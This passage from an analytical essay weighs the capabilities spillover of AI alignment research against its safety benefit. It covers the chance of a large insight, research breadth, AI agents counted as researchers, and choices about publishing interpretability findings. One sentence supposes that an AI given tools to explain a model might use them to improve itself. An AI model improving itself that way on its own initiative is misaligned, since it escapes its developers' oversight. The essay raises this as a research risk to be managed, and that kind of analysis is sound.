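The last row requires more than 200 times as much safety gain as the first, which hardly any single project could supply. Most of the difference comes from two inputs that nobody can measure well, the chance of a large insight and its size. In the original example, the large insight accounts for nearly three-quarters of the expected spillover, even though it will probably never happen. A researcher whose last five projects did no visible harm has therefore learned little about the largest source of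 expected harm from the sixth. At 2 percentage points of risk per year, the published estimates of RLHF's spillover, from a few days to eight weeks, would require reducing risk by about 0.02 to 0.3 points.

The value of a year is just as uncertain and may change over time. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the question only from the standpoint of people already alive, many of whom will die of old age or disease if superintelligence never arrives. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In many of his models, the best plan is to move quickly until AGI is possible and then pause briefly. On that view, losing a day now does little harm compared with losing one during the pause. Delay itself also does harm, which the example leaves out. People who give great weight to future generations would usually accept much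 longer delays to reduce the risk.

One of Soares's readers similarly values the time between roughly understanding how advanced AI will work and having strong superintelligence. This reader guesses that each doubling of that time is worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. Another reader doubts that there will be any such time, and expects people to build superintelligence before they understand it. Anyone who agrees with the second reader should care more about time lost today.

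Estimates like these are also easy to skew. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* predicts that someone who joins an AI company to work on alignment will usually look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for one just good enough to defend to friends. People who have many ideas and can easily drop them should do better than people attached to one big idea. A team can partly protect itself by asking outsiders to estimate the chance of a large insight before the team sees their figures.

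### Where breadth enters

Breadth can affect both how much research accelerates AI capabilities and how much it reduces risk. It may add to the acceleration by raising the chance of a large insight. If breadth doubled the odds of one, as in the earlier invented example, a 1% chance would become about 2%. Expected acceleration would rise from 0.41 to 0.71 days, and the risk reduction needed to offset it would rise from 0.0022 to 0.0039 percentage points.

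A broad project reduces more kinds of risk. Suppose there are ten equally dangerous alignment failures, and a narrow project makes one of them slightly less likely. A broad project that did the same for all ten would reduce the total risk about ten times as much, with only 1.7 times the spillover. It would still reduce more risk per day of acceleration unless its effect on each failure was less than about a sixth of the narrow project's.

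This comparison keeps the premises of the argument from breadth but reverses its conclusion, since broad research can have more spillover and still be the better choice. But the benefit is tenfold only if the project works against all ten failures, and a proposal's claim of breadth is weak evidence that it does. A vague plan that might help a little with everything could have almost no effect on each failure and still carry the chance of a large insight.

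Breadth should also count only once. After the researchers have described who would use their tool and how, its breadth matters mainly for judging unforeseen uses.

### When AI agents do the research

Many of these estimates began as counts of people. Carey's 3% is a share of the AI world's effort, and people often estimate such shares by counting safety researchers. In 2026, AI agents do a growing part of the research at leading companies, so counting employees no longer measures how much work goes into each area.

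Suppose a company has 200 safety researchers and 800 capabilities researchers, so that 20% of its research is on safety by headcount. It also runs 1,000 agents on safety and 49,000 on capabilities, each of which does a tenth as much as a person. Counting the agents, safety gets the equivalent of 300 people and capabilities 5,700, so safety's true share is 5%. Carey's threshold falls from 0.25 to about 0.05, and a project with a ratio of 0.1 changes from harmful to helpful. The project is the same, but the world is more dangerous because a smaller share of research goes to safety, so the threshold is not a good measure of how safe things are.

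Counting agents instead of people doesn't solve the problem. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* discusses how much the difficulty of dividing research among many workers could slow progress after AI automates research. If research output grew only with the square root of the number of agents, a hundred times as many agents would produce ten times as much research. Other differences could speed progress up. Epoch AI notes that an AI system's judgement about which research to pursue could improve much faster than a person's, and that AI systems, unlike employees, presumably won't leave to start competing companies.

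Agents also change who can use a result and how soon others would have found it. A company can have agents read every new safety paper and test any idea that might improve a model, so obscurity gives less protection than it did when the essay on dual-use research guessed that the relevant crowd was about ten. But other groups' agents might also rediscover the idea sooner. In the worked example, suppose the tool's users now account for 60% of progress instead of 20%, and others would build it within two months instead of a year. The first change triples the research spillover and the second divides it by six, so together they halve it, from 0.07 days to under 0.04.

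The safety gain shrinks for the same reason only if other people's agents would also have done the safety research. Companies may not assign agents to it, and agents may be worse at it because its results are harder to check. A better estimate would therefore use how much computing power companies give each kind of research, adjusted for how well agents do it, but outsiders rarely have those figures.

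### Choosing what to publish

A project that narrowly fails the test can sometimes pass if its researchers limit who sees the results. Gooen and Shovelain count a capabilities finding as a leak only if it reaches the group that eventually builds advanced AI. Safety organisations could therefore share risky findings with one another. Researchers can also choose an option between silence and a conference talk, such as a private document for a few trusted colleagues, a post on a specialist forum, or a public preprint.

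Secrecy also reduces the safety gain. Other researchers can't build on a private result, correct its mistakes or learn the field from it, and young researchers need publications to get jobs. The choice between publishing and sharing privately depends on how large this reduction is. Suppose that private sharing would cut the spillover in the worked example from 0.41 days to 0.10, but would halve the safety gain. If publication would cut the risk by 0.005 percentage points, it is better, with a net gain of about 0.0028 points compared with 0.0020 for private sharing. If publication would cut the risk by only 0.003 points, private sharing is slightly better, at 0.0010 compared with 0.0008.

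*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concludes that most good interpretability research should stay unpublished because understanding leads to capability gains, although the two papers it examines, H3 and Hyena, will probably not bring advanced AI much closer. Soares would like a network of organisations that share findings freely and promise not to use them to build stronger models. Nanda, by contrast, wants a large and open field. He thinks that choosing what to study matters much more than deciding whether to publish, since a team whose findings are too dangerous to share would usually have done better to study something else.

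Mckernon (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, sets out Shovelain's later thinking on how to make that choice. Methods that reveal an AI's values should be safer than methods that reveal its plans, because a developer could use knowledge of the plans to make the AI plan better. Tools that explain a model to people are safer than tools that explain it to another AI, which might use them to improve itself. Very specialised findings, such as how one small network does modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps round, like the hours on a clock), are unlikely to help anyone build a stronger model, but focusing on them trades breadth for safety. Mckernon adds that if cautious researchers left the field, companies would carry on for commercial reasons and might publicise their results more recklessly. However, so many commercial researchers may already work on interpretability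 that the departures would make little difference.

Publication is hard to reverse, and the danger of a result may not be obvious when it appears. A team might publish nineteen harmless findings, then realise that combining them with a twentieth would make models much more capable. The team can withhold the twentieth, but readers of the other nineteen might work it out. Researchers should therefore estimate the spillover of a whole line of work before they publish its first result. But a commenter on *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* warned that secrecy can also leave safety researchers ignorant of where AI is going. Some of these researchers had foreseen that people would soon turn language models into agents but kept quiet, so the development surprised many of their colleagues.
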